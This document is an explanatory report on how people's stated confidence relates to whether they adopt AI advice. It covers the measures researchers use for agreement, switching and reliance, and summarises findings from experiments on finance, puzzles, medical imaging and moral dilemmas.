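# How users' stated confidence relates to their acceptance of AI outputs

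## What confidence, agreement and reliance mean

Researchers who study how people work with AI systems often ask participants how sure they are of an answer, then compare the replies with whether participants adopt the AI's answer or keep their own. This comparison is easy to misread because "confidence" can refer to several different judgments and "accepting" an AI's answer to several different acts.

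Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave personal finance questions to 455 people in the United States. One question was where to put some money for five years at no risk. The five options were 5% interest compounded once a year, 4.94% or 4.7% compounded twice a year, and 4.8% compounded monthly or quarterly.

Suppose a participant picks the account that pays 4.8% compounded monthly, thinking that frequent compounding beats a higher headline rate, and rates their confidence at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then see a message from an AI adviser that goes through the interest calculation and recommends the account that pays 5% once a year. (Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, drafted these messages, and the researchers edited and checked them.) The participant sees the question again with their first choice still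 marked, keeps or changes it, and rates their confidence in the AI's recommendation from 0 to 100.

A 4.8% rate compounded monthly comes to about 4.91% a year, so the AI is right. Participants never learned whether the AI was right on this or any other question.

In the two-stage procedure, people answer alone, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and found some version of this procedure in 20. The first answer is a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's. If the AI's answer is on screen from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person would have reached it anyway.

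### What a person can be confident about

The 70 in the example is *initial confidence*, which is how sure a person says they are of their own answer before seeing the AI's. In theory, according to *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, confidence in a decision corresponds to the probability that the choice was correct. A rating of 70 would then mean a seven in ten chance of being right. *Calibration* is how closely such ratings match the share of answers that turn out correct. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who says 70 every time and gets seven answers in ten right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because their right and wrong answers get the same rating.

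*Final confidence* is how sure a person says they are of the answer they submit after seeing the AI's. Wolczynski and colleagues did not ask for it, but Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 27 master's students to work out the missing panel in abstract visual patterns. They recorded each student's answer and confidence, rated from 1 to 5, at three points: before any help, after the AI's answer, and after an explanation of that answer. The AI's answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 10 of the 16 puzzles, or from DCNet, a neural network for this type of puzzle that averages about 88% on standard test items.

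Subtracting initial from final confidence measures the effect of the AI only when the person keeps their answer. If the participant with the savings question switches, the first rating is about the 4.8% account and the final one is about the 5% account, so the subtraction compares confidence in two different answers.

*Confidence in the AI* is how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right, on one case or in general. It is separate from self-confidence, so a participant can be 70% sure of their own choice and, a minute later, 80% sure of a recommendation that contradicts it. The two ratings can also relate to acceptance in opposite ways. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in their own planning abilities submitted answers less like the AI's advice, while people who were more confident in the AI submitted answers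 more like it. The study measured acceptance as the similarity between the two texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Agreement, switching and reliance

If the participant gives up the monthly account for the one that pays 5%, the choice counts as both *agreement* and *switching*. It is agreement because the final answer matches the AI's, and switching because the participant started with a different answer. *Acceptance* is the general word for adopting an AI output. Studies use it for either agreement or switching, so what each figure means depends on which one the study measured.

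People can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. A participant who chose the 5% account and then read a message praising it agrees with the AI, but would have chosen the same account without the message. In the finance experiment, about 75% of people's initial answers to the first two questions were sound, and the AI confirmed every sound choice. Agreement would therefore have been around 75% even if nobody had read the advice. After the advice, 91 to 92% of answers were sound. Most of that agreement reflects what people already knew, so the high rate does not show heavy dependence on the AI.

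Switching excludes this overlap because it can only happen when the user's and the AI's answers differ. Researchers can also count switches on questions that have no correct answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, used a decision about whether to approve a budget. The AI assistant argued that the budget was too high, and the study counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant.

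*Reliance* is the behaviour of letting the AI's output determine what one does. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define its level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They argue that the level cannot be defined when the two are the same.

Even a switch is imperfect evidence of reliance. The messages in the finance experiment typically contained 150 to 250 words of reasoning, so one participant may have switched because an AI recommended it, while another may have read about compounding, redone the sum and seen the mistake. The switching rate counts both the same way. It also misses the reliance of people who were wavering and kept their choice only because the AI confirmed it.

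### Right and wrong answers

Correctness is separate from confidence and acceptance, and can vary while both stay the same. Suppose the participant correctly accepts a recommendation to switch to the 5% account and reports a final confidence of 95. If an equally fluent message had recommended the 4.7% account, switching to that account with the same confidence would have been a mistake.

*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is failing to follow it when it is right. Both terms describe what the user does. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code that contains security holes. The programmer has over-relied regardless of how they feel about the tool or how sure they were when they accepted the code.

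When a person and an AI give different answers, one of which is right, and the person chooses between them, there are four possible outcomes. The table follows the scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) but uses this report's terms where the paper's differ.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | The AI's advice corrects an error |
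| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | The person avoids the AI's error |

Researchers differ on how to score cases where a person and an AI start with the same wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that counts these cases as over-reliance, because the person ends up agreeing with incorrect advice. A newer method excludes them, because the person would have made the mistake unaided. The newer method seems to measure the AI's influence better, since the older one can make people look gullible merely because they and the AI find the same questions hard.

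An experiment's design also limits which errors its participants can make. In Wolczynski and colleagues' finance study, the AI's recommendation was always sound, so participants could under-rely on it but not over-rely on it. Even the under-reliance must be interpreted carefully, because each question had two sound options, and on the last two questions the AI always recommended something other than the participant's first choice. A participant who had already picked a sound option lost nothing by ignoring the advice.

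Scoring each case by its outcome can count errors as over-reliance even when the user followed the best available policy. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten, and a user knows that rate but can't tell which answers are wrong. If the user is right less often alone, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, yet by the definitions above this produces over-reliance in one case out of ten. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition partly because it doesn't separate what a person could have known from how things turned out. They would call someone over-reliant only if that person chose the AI's answer more often than a rational decision-maker would with the same information. This seems right for judging a person's habits, but this report uses the case-by-case definitions because they remain in wide use and anyone with an answer key can apply them. Under these definitions, a single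 instance of over-reliance is an error, but not necessarily one the user could have avoided.

### Self-confidence and trust

Psychologists use "local" for confidence in one answer, such as being 70% sure about a savings account, and "global" for a broader self-assessment, such as thinking of oneself as good with money. *The future of metacognition research* gives the example of a student whose confidence in one exam answer influences their estimate of how they did on the whole exam, which influences their view of their academic ability. Global confidence may also influence local confidence.

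Wolczynski and colleagues measured both by having participants rate their own financial skill on a short scale before starting, then rate each answer. The researchers labelled those with the highest skill ratings, about a quarter of the sample, "perceived experts". The figures below cover the last two questions, for the people who received advice on every question.

| | Perceived experts (55 people) | Everyone else (158 people) |
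|---|---|---|
| Mean initial confidence (0–100) | 70 | 47 |
| Initial answers that were sound | 65% | 61% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 38% | 73% |
| Final answers that were sound | 78% | 90% |

The perceived experts were much more confident than the others but hardly more accurate. They ended up less accurate because they rejected more advice that would have corrected them. General self-confidence was also linked to switching independently of confidence in the particular answer. With initial confidence in that answer and several other factors held constant, the perceived experts' odds of switching (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) were only about a third of everyone else's. A study that measures only one kind of self-confidence can therefore miss part of what keeps people from taking advice. The comparison is between people who already differed, and a group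 of 55 is small, so it cannot establish that feeling like an expert caused the resistance.

Trust is distinct from confidence and reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They place it in a sequence of beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Confidence in the AI comes before trust in this sequence because it is a belief about how likely the AI is to be right, and reliance comes after trust because it is a behaviour.

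Factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time. A high trust score is therefore weak evidence that someone followed an AI on any given occasion.

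### Where the question came from

One line of research on confidence began before chatbots, with industrial automation. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They contrast this with paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and gave up part of the benefit. Engineers called these failures misuse and disuse, and the terms over-reliance and under-reliance developed from them. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant, using either manual control or automatic controllers. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant manually, and the two ratings together tracked whether they used manual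 or automatic control.

Meanwhile, psychologists were studying advice between people. Their standard set-up is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A "judge" makes an estimate, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, sees an advisor's estimate, and may then revise their own. Much of the work on AI uses this procedure with a machine as the advisor.

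In the older literature on advice, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, and 48% when the description suggested it would be good. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes neglect of advice to people's confidence in their first decision combined with little trust in the advice.

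### Why the distinctions matter

A confidence rating takes one extra click to collect, while measuring whether people used an AI well requires an answer key, a record of their first answers, and enough cases in which the AI was wrong. Researchers and designers are therefore somewhat tempted to use the rating as a substitute. Raees and Papangelis found confidence ratings in 8 of their 22 experiments, more than any other self-report they list, and concluded that such impressions do not necessarily indicate whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

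The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that confidence ratings can mislead. The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after reading or viewing the explanation. Their mean confidence at the same three points was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 out of 5. The shifts in confidence and the sample are both small. Still, a designer who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the AI's answers didn't help the students and the explanations did, even though the whole gain in accuracy came from the answers.

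## How studies measure the link

To relate confidence to acceptance, researchers need a confidence rating for each case and a way to tell whether the AI changed what the person did. The AI's effect is harder to measure, and a poor choice of measure can hide a strong link.

### Recording the first answer or inferring it

The two-stage procedure deals with this by recording the person's answer before showing the AI's suggestion. In many real tools, though, the suggestion is already on screen when the person starts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 4 included a design in which the suggestion was there from the start.

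Without a first answer, researchers can still estimate the AI's influence if they know how often people match it when they work alone. Suppose people without help give the AI's answer on 50 cases in 100, and comparable people who can see the AI's answer give it on 80. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI confirms, 30 of the 50 would-be disagreements must have ended in a switch:

*inferred switching rate = (agreement with the AI visible − agreement without it) ÷ (1 − agreement without it)*

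Here that is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%.

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated how often people switched to an AI's answer when only their final answers were recorded. They had 60 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, sometimes alone and sometimes with suggestions from VGG-19, an image-recognition network. Each person worked with one of three versions of the network, tuned to be less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. The researchers used the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, and from these the chance that a person would have classified a particular picture correctly alone. They then calculated how often people must have switched to produce the answers they gave with the AI visible. Another 75 people did the task in two stages, so the researchers could observe their switching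 directly, and the inferred and observed patterns were similar.

The inference is less reliable for studying confidence than this success suggests. When people see the AI's answer from the start, researchers can't measure their initial confidence either, because any rating they give may already reflect what the AI said. Tejeda and colleagues had to model both the missing ratings and the missing answers. The two-stage procedure is less realistic, but it records people's initial answers and their initial confidence.

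### Agreement and switching

With a first answer on record, the two most common measures are simple fractions:

*agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases*

*switching rate = first answers given up for the AI's ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's*

Different measures can give opposite impressions of the same behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a user works through 200 two-option cases, feeling confident on 100 and unsure on the other 100. The AI is right on 80% of each set, and its errors are independent of the user's.

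| | Confident cases | Unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| User's first answer is right | 90 | 50 |
| User right, AI wrong | 18 | 10 |
| User wrong, AI right | 8 | 40 |
| First answer differs from the AI's | 26 | 50 |
| User switches to the AI's answer | 5 | 30 |
| Final answer matches the AI's | 79 | 80 |
| **Agreement rate** | **79%** | **80%** |
| **Switching rate** | **19%** | **60%** |

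With only two options, the user and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. In the confident cases, the AI is wrong on 18 of the 90 that the user got right, and right on 8 of the 10 that the user got wrong. They therefore disagree on 26 cases and agree on 74 from the start. The user then switches to the AI's answer in five cases, which raises final agreement to 79. In the unsure cases, they agree on 50 at the start, and 30 switches raise that to 80.

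A user may be about three times as likely to switch to the AI's answer when unsure, yet agree with the AI at nearly the same rate whether sure or unsure. This can happen because the user's confident answers tend to be right, as do the AI's, so they often match without the AI influencing the user. A researcher who had only the final answers would conclude that confidence made no difference.

Studies also use different denominators for the switching rate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only disagreements, as the table does, but *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines the rate as the probability, over all cases, that AI assistance changes the decision. By that definition, the user's rates are 5% and 30%. An all-case rate is useful for estimating how often a tool changes decisions, but it is a worse guide to how readily someone defers to the AI, because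 it also rises with the number of disagreements, and this user has nearly twice as many when unsure.

### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, people often move only part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

If someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, sees an AI suggest 1870 and changes their answer to 1865, they have moved 15 of the 20 years toward the AI's answer, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it gives 1.

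The formula divides by zero when the first answer equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A person who starts at 1868, sees 1870 and moves to 1860 gets a weight of −4. Researchers therefore usually limit the weight to between −1 and 1. Some also take absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which turns that −4 into +4 and makes a move away from the advice look like a strong move towards it.

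Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used this measure for questions with two options. More than 1,100 crowdworkers did tasks such as identifying which of two cities a photograph showed, and answered on a slider from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other. The advice labeled as AI was actually the average answer of about 50 people, with random adjustments, and was right in 73 to 81% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers counted a response as changed only if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its width, and capped the weight at 5 to include people who ended up surer than the advice.

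Using one slider to record both a participant's answer and their confidence saves a question, but it merges the two. A participant who goes from 60% to 75% sure of the same answer counts as having taken advice, even though their answer hasn't changed. The initial slider position also appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for weight of advice, so a correlation between initial confidence and weight of advice can come partly from the arithmetic. Asking for the answer and the confidence separately avoids this.

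### Following right and wrong advice

None of these measures separates good switches from bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair that does:

*relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following the AI ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong*

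Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which discards a lot of data. Of the 200 cases in the example, 48 count towards the first measure and 28 towards the second.

The two figures need to be read together, because someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. If 24 of the user's 30 switches on the unsure cases went to right answers, relative AI reliance is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. These add up to 100%, as they always do in a two-option task when a person follows right and wrong advice at the same rate. Only a total above 100% shows that the person has some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

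By that test, the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment did poorly. In the experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. It was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on half. Among people who got advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, a total of only 101.5%. People followed the AI about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it looks more like a general habit of keeping one's own answer. With explanations, the total was 108%.

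Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate habit from judgement with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell signals from noise. Their hit rate is how often people follow correct advice, and their false-alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice. The formulas are:

*discrimination of advice = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

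Across ten datasets, in which various AI systems were right 77% of the time on average, people who disagreed with the AI adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and incorrect advice in about 20%. Converting these proportions into positions on the normal curve with the function z gives a discrimination of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6, where a positive bias means a tendency to reject advice. People were therefore somewhat able to tell good advice from bad but strongly tended to keep their own answers. A low switching rate among confident people could come from a stronger tendency to keep their answers, better discrimination or both.

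### Measures of influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue for measuring how far the AI moved people from where they started. Their central measure is:

*influence index = chance-corrected agreement of final answers with the AI − chance-corrected agreement of first answers with the AI*

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two sets of answers match no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they match perfectly. If both options come up equally often in the 200-case example, chance-corrected agreement rises from about 0.48 to 0.58 on the confident cases and from 0 to 0.60 on the unsure ones. The influence index is therefore about 0.10 for the confident cases and 0.60 for the unsure ones, a difference that was not visible in the agreement rate.

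The same thing happens with real clinicians. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies, two of which had nearly identical agreement rates:

| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 12 | 7 |
| Images | 120 | 12 |
| AI | Simulated, 80% right | ResNeXt-50 image network, 78% right |
| Agreement rate | 71% | 72% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, out of all recommendations | 3% | 19% |
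| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The X-ray figures are rough because seven doctors each judged only twelve images, for a total of 84 decisions. Still, it is hard to guess from 71% and 72% that one case showed no measurable influence and the other a fair amount.

Their framework has several other measures. *Dominance strength* is the share of all recommendations after which people changed their answer in any direction, and *deference strength* is the share after which they changed it to the AI's. Each has an *orientation*, which is good changes minus bad ones, divided by all changes. *Automation bias* compares how often wrong advice talks people out of a right answer with how often they resist it:

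*automation bias = [m ÷ (N − m)] ÷ [k ÷ (N − k)]*

Here m is the number of right answers given up for wrong advice, k is the number kept despite it, and N is the total number of cases. A value of 1 means people give up and keep right answers equally often when the advice is wrong. *Self-anchoring bias* is the same calculation for right advice that people reject or accept, and it reached 6.94 in the MRI study.

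One measure uses confidence directly. The *appropriate reliance level* is the share of cases that end well, and it covers cases where the person and the AI agreed all along. If both were right, the case counts only when the person's confidence went up, and if both were wrong, only when it went down. *Appropriate influence* then adjusts for chance:

*appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed level) ÷ (1 − level expected by chance)*

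Measuring changes in confidence makes sense because an AI can influence people without changing their answers. But a radiologist who is right, rates their confidence 6 out of 6 and then hears the AI agree can't give a higher rating, so the case counts as a failure. The chance level also assumes that confidence rises half the time and falls half the time, though on a six-point scale it may often stay the same. The score for appropriate influence in the MRI study was −0.59, and some of that could come from doctors who were already right and fully confident.

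### Estimating the link

The simplest summary is the correlation between confidence ratings and outcomes across cases, which runs from −1 to 1. In the 200-case example, being confident has a correlation of −0.01 with agreeing with the AI. Among the 76 disagreements, it has a correlation of −0.39 with switching.

Most researchers go on to logistic regression, which suits outcomes that either happen or don't and lets them allow for other factors. In its basic form:

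*log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × confidence*

Logistic regression can measure the link with the equation log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × confidence, where p is the probability that a user switches to the AI's answer and e^b is the odds ratio for one more unit of confidence. For example, suppose confidence is coded as 0 for unsure and 1 for confident. If a user's odds of switching are 5 to 21 when confident and 30 to 20 when unsure, the odds ratio is 0.24 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.16.

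Each participant answers many questions, and one person's answers resemble each other. A basic regression treats every answer as if it came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues had 206 disagreements but only 27 students. They used generalized estimating equations, a version of logistic regression that accounts for this clustering, and adjusted for whether the AI was right, whether the student's first answer was right and which model supplied the advice. The odds ratio was 0.58 for each extra point of initial confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers chose it after the fact.

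The size of a coefficient like this depends on the confidence scale. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used a scale from 0 to 100, and each extra point of confidence lowered the chance of changing a decision by 0.49 percentage points. If the slope held throughout, the difference between the bottom and top of the scale would be about 49 points. The puzzle study found a similar difference of 46 points, with adoption of the AI's answer falling from 82% at the lowest confidence rating to 36% at the highest.

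### Differences between people and within one person

"Confident people switch less" and "people switch less when they are confident" sound alike, but either can be true without the other. Consider two people who each disagree with an AI 20 times:

| | Confidence rating | Disagreements | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Ana | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 60 | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 6 |

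Ana and Ben are both less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. For each of them, 20 more points of confidence multiply the odds of switching by 0.375. Yet Ben, whose average confidence rating is 70, switches 70% of the time, while Ana, whose average is 40, switches 30% of the time. When all 40 answers are pooled, the correlation between confidence and switching is +0.22, even though the relationship is negative for each person. Perhaps Ben gives high ratings to everything and also happens to like the AI.

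Giving each person their own baseline in the regression, a common way to handle repeated answers, doesn't fully solve this. A single confidence coefficient can still blend the two patterns. The remedy is to split each rating in two:

*within-person part = rating on this case − the person's average rating*

*between-person part = the person's average rating*

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured how people's trust in an AI relates to their willingness to delegate to it. The researchers showed 56 people, mostly engineering students, answers to questions about short videos. Some answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, some were correct answers labelled as the AI's, and some contained deliberate errors. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar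 task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check it, or delegate fully. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing an option that relied more on the AI were 15 times as high. For participants whose average trust was one point higher than others', the odds were 80 times as high.

The between-person and within-person links had the same direction in this study, though the between-person estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 28 to 231. That estimate rests on 56 averages, one per person, no matter how many ratings each person gives. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) separated the two links in the same way for financial advice and found that trust and reliance were linked within people. Both studies concern trust in the AI, so they show how to do the analysis but can't establish how self-confidence relates to reliance.

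Which pattern matters depends on the purpose. A designer deciding when to show a warning needs the within-person pattern, because the warning has to depend on a person's doubts about a particular case, while a manager deciding which staff to train needs the between-person pattern.

### Sources of error

Differences in difficulty between cases can produce a link between confidence and acceptance even if confidence has no effect. On a very noisy picture, people feel unsure, and they may also switch to the AI's answer because they could see nothing and had no answer of their own to defend. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance often ignore difficulty. It can matter more than who the participants are. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave each case and each person a separate baseline. The odds of relying appropriately were about 2.5 times as high on a case one standard deviation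 easier than average as on an average case, while the baselines hardly differed between people. Confidence is useful partly because it reflects how hard a case is, but a figure adjusted for difficulty leaves that out and shows only whether surer people switch less on the same case.

Rating scales lose information too. Tejeda and colleagues offered only low, medium and high, so a hunch and a well-founded belief can get the same label. This usually makes a link look weaker than it is. People also use scales differently, and one person's "medium" may be another's "high". Subtracting each person's average corrects for someone who rates everything 20 points higher, but not for someone who uses only the middle of the scale. To account for these differences, Tejeda and colleagues estimated each participant's cut-offs between the three labels and how closely their ratings followed their chance of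 being right.

Analysing only disagreements is the right way to measure switching, but these cases aren't typical. The user in the 200-case example is right on 90% of all confident cases but on only 18 of the 26 (69%) where the AI disagrees. Disagreements therefore can't show how well calibrated someone is, and the accuracy of the user's final answers is a separate question. Disagreements are also scarce where people are confident, so the estimate of switching is least certain there.

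The experiment's design can distort the selection further. In the puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues ended each block once a student had disagreed with the AI four times or seen eight puzzles. This kept the number of disagreements per student nearly equal, but students who disagreed early saw fewer puzzles. Each puzzle also had eight answer options, so a student and the AI could give different wrong answers, and a student who changed an answer did not necessarily adopt the AI's or improve on the original.

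The timing of the question also matters, because a rating given before the advice can help predict what the person does with it, while a later rating may be a result of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues added up the change in confidence over all 16 reviews, including those where people had switched answers and the two ratings were therefore about different answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* measured confidence before and after the task and used the earlier ratings to predict the later ones, with separate models for self-confidence and confidence in the AI. Studies that pool early and late ratings risk cancelling out a real link, because timing can reverse its sign.

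Finally, the questions may change what people do. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of giving veterinary radiologists an AI's reading of X-ray images. Whether the AI was right or wrong, they agreed with it more when they saw its reading at once than when they first had to record a provisional view. Two-stage experiments may therefore understate how much people accept from tools that show their answer immediately. Tejeda and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two designs, with 57, 62 and 68% right for the three networks when the AI's answer was visible at once and 56, 61 and 65% in two stages. Both results can hold because people who accept more right advice and more wrong advice can end up equally accurate.

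Asking users to rate their confidence could itself change how often they accept the AI's answers, separately from any effect of asking them for an answer. An experiment could test this by asking a random half of its participants for ratings and comparing how often the two halves accept the AI's answers.

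## Confidence before the advice and the decision to accept it

In most experiments that measure both confidence and acceptance, people who are more confident in their own answer are less likely to switch to the AI's. Several estimates of this link are similar in size, but one direct test found no link. It is still unclear why confident people keep their own answers.

### The visual puzzle experiment

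The puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues shows the pattern most plainly, although only 27 students took part. Students answered each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The researchers chose fairly hard puzzles so that students would have a reason to consider the AI's answers. They told the students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and paid them 10 shekels for every correct answer.

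In the 206 disagreements, the switching rate fell from 81.8% at a confidence rating of 1 to 35.9% at a rating of 5 (odds ratio per point 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75).

A short calculation connects the odds ratio to the percentages. A switching rate of 81.8% means odds of 0.818 ÷ 0.182, or about 4.5 switches for every answer kept. Going from a rating of 1 to a rating of 5 takes four steps:

*4.5 × 0.58⁴ ≈ 0.51*

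Odds of 0.51 correspond to a probability of 0.51 ÷ 1.51, or 34%, close to the 35.9% that the researchers observed. The two figures need not match exactly, because the regression adjusts for other factors and the raw percentages don't. The 0.58 means that students' odds of switching fell by 42% with each extra point, not that their probability of switching did. The first extra point takes the odds from 4.5 to 2.6, which lowers the probability of switching from 82% to 72%.

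The direction of the link is fairly secure, but its exact size is uncertain. With an odds ratio of 0.45, the same calculation gives a switching rate of about 16% at the top of the scale, and with 0.75 it gives about 59%. The average rating was 3.66, so the 81.8% switching rate at the lowest rating probably rests on few cases. The analysis was also exploratory, and because a block ended after four disagreements, the mix of puzzles depended partly on each student's own answers.

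The confident students were not necessarily wrong to hold out. The AI had an advertised record of 76%, but the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix imply that it was right only about half the time when it contradicted a student (108 of 206 disagreements). Cohen and colleagues also caution that resisting the AI could help or hurt.

Still, the students' confidence was not well founded on average. Before seeing any advice, they rated their confidence above the middle of the scale but got only 37.0% of the puzzles right. After seeing the AI's answers, they got about 50% right, far below the 76% accuracy they had been told to expect from the AI.

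### Larger samples and questions without right answers

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* reports a much larger test. In August 2023, 216 people in the United Kingdom used medical data to judge whether patients had cardiovascular disease, and match statistics to judge whether the home team had won a football match. The advice came from models built with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method for tables of data, which were right on 65% of the patients and 60% of the matches. Participants saw the advice only when it contradicted them, which happened 2,669 times, and they changed their answer in 44.77% of those cases.

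*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* reports a coefficient of −0.028 for each point of confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. One step on a five-point scale covers a quarter of the range, which is equivalent to 25 points on this scale. A 25-point increase in confidence roughly halved the odds of switching (*e* raised to the power −0.028 × 25 is about 0.50).

Both experiments used questions with right answers. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which have none. They gave two dilemmas to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. In the switch dilemma, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the person can stop the trolley only by pushing a man to his death.

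Participants rated each action on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate", then rated their confidence in that judgment and how difficult it had been. They next watched a recording of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, generating an argument against their judgment, read the argument aloud, and judged the action again. In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants moved to the other side of the scale, as did 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

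Higher initial confidence predicted lower odds of these reversals in the switch dilemma, with an odds ratio of 0.57 per point. The footbridge estimate was in the same direction but weaker, at 0.74, and it was inconclusive because the interval just included 1, which would mean no link. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the results don't show that confidence matters in one dilemma and not the other.

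| Study | AI and task | AI right when it disagreed | Odds ratio for a quarter of the confidence scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DCNet, visual puzzles | 52% | 0.58 (0.45–0.75) |
| *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* | XGBoost, heart disease and football | 62% | 0.50 (about 0.4–0.6) |
| Tamura and colleagues | GPT-4o, switch dilemma | No right answer | 0.57 (0.41–0.81) |
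| Tamura and colleagues | GPT-4o, footbridge dilemma | No right answer | 0.74 (0.54–1.01) |

The estimates are strikingly similar given how different the tasks are, but the comparison is rough because the three experiments worded their confidence questions differently and the regressions adjusted for different things. The measure in the moral study may also create part of the link. Crossing the midpoint takes only one step from "somewhat inappropriate" but three from "definitely inappropriate". If people with extreme views also feel surer of them, which seems likely, confident people would reverse less often even if the argument moved everyone by the same amount.

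Numerical estimates show the same tendency. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) asked people for a range around each risk estimate instead of a confidence rating, with a wider range meaning lower confidence. In a preregistered analysis, people who gave wider ranges revised their estimates more after seeing an algorithm's advice.

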